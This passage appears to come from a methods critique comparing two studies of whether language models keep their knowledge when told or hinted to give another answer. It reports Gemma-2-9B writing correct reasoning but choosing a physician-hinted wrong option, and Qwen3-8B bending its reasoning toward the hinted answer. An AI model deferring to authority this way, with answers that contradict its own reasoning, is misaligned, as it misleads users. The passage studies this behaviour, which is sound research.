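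*Silent Dissent* reports the same problem. The paper first tried to read answer letters, and tested the method by having a coordinator tell the model which letter to report, regardless of the model's own answer. The model's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. An instruction about what to write should not erase a model's medical or geographical knowledge, so the missing letter is weak evidence about what the model knows. Because of this failure, the paper looked for an unstated step instead.

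An example from the authority study supports this. Without a hint, Gemma-2-9B correctly derived that a patient with diabetes would have low pH, low bicarbonate, and raised ammonium and potassium. With the physician's hint, it wrote the same reasoning but chose an option that listed raised bicarbonate. In another example, though, the reasoning changed too. Qwen3-8B attributed a caramel-like smell to the wrong disease to reach the hinted answer.

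The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, but the claim that authority erases knowledge is not well supported. A direct comparison would require asking the same models the same two-step questions, attributing the wrong answer to either three peers or one expert, and using both read-outs for the unstated step and the final answer.
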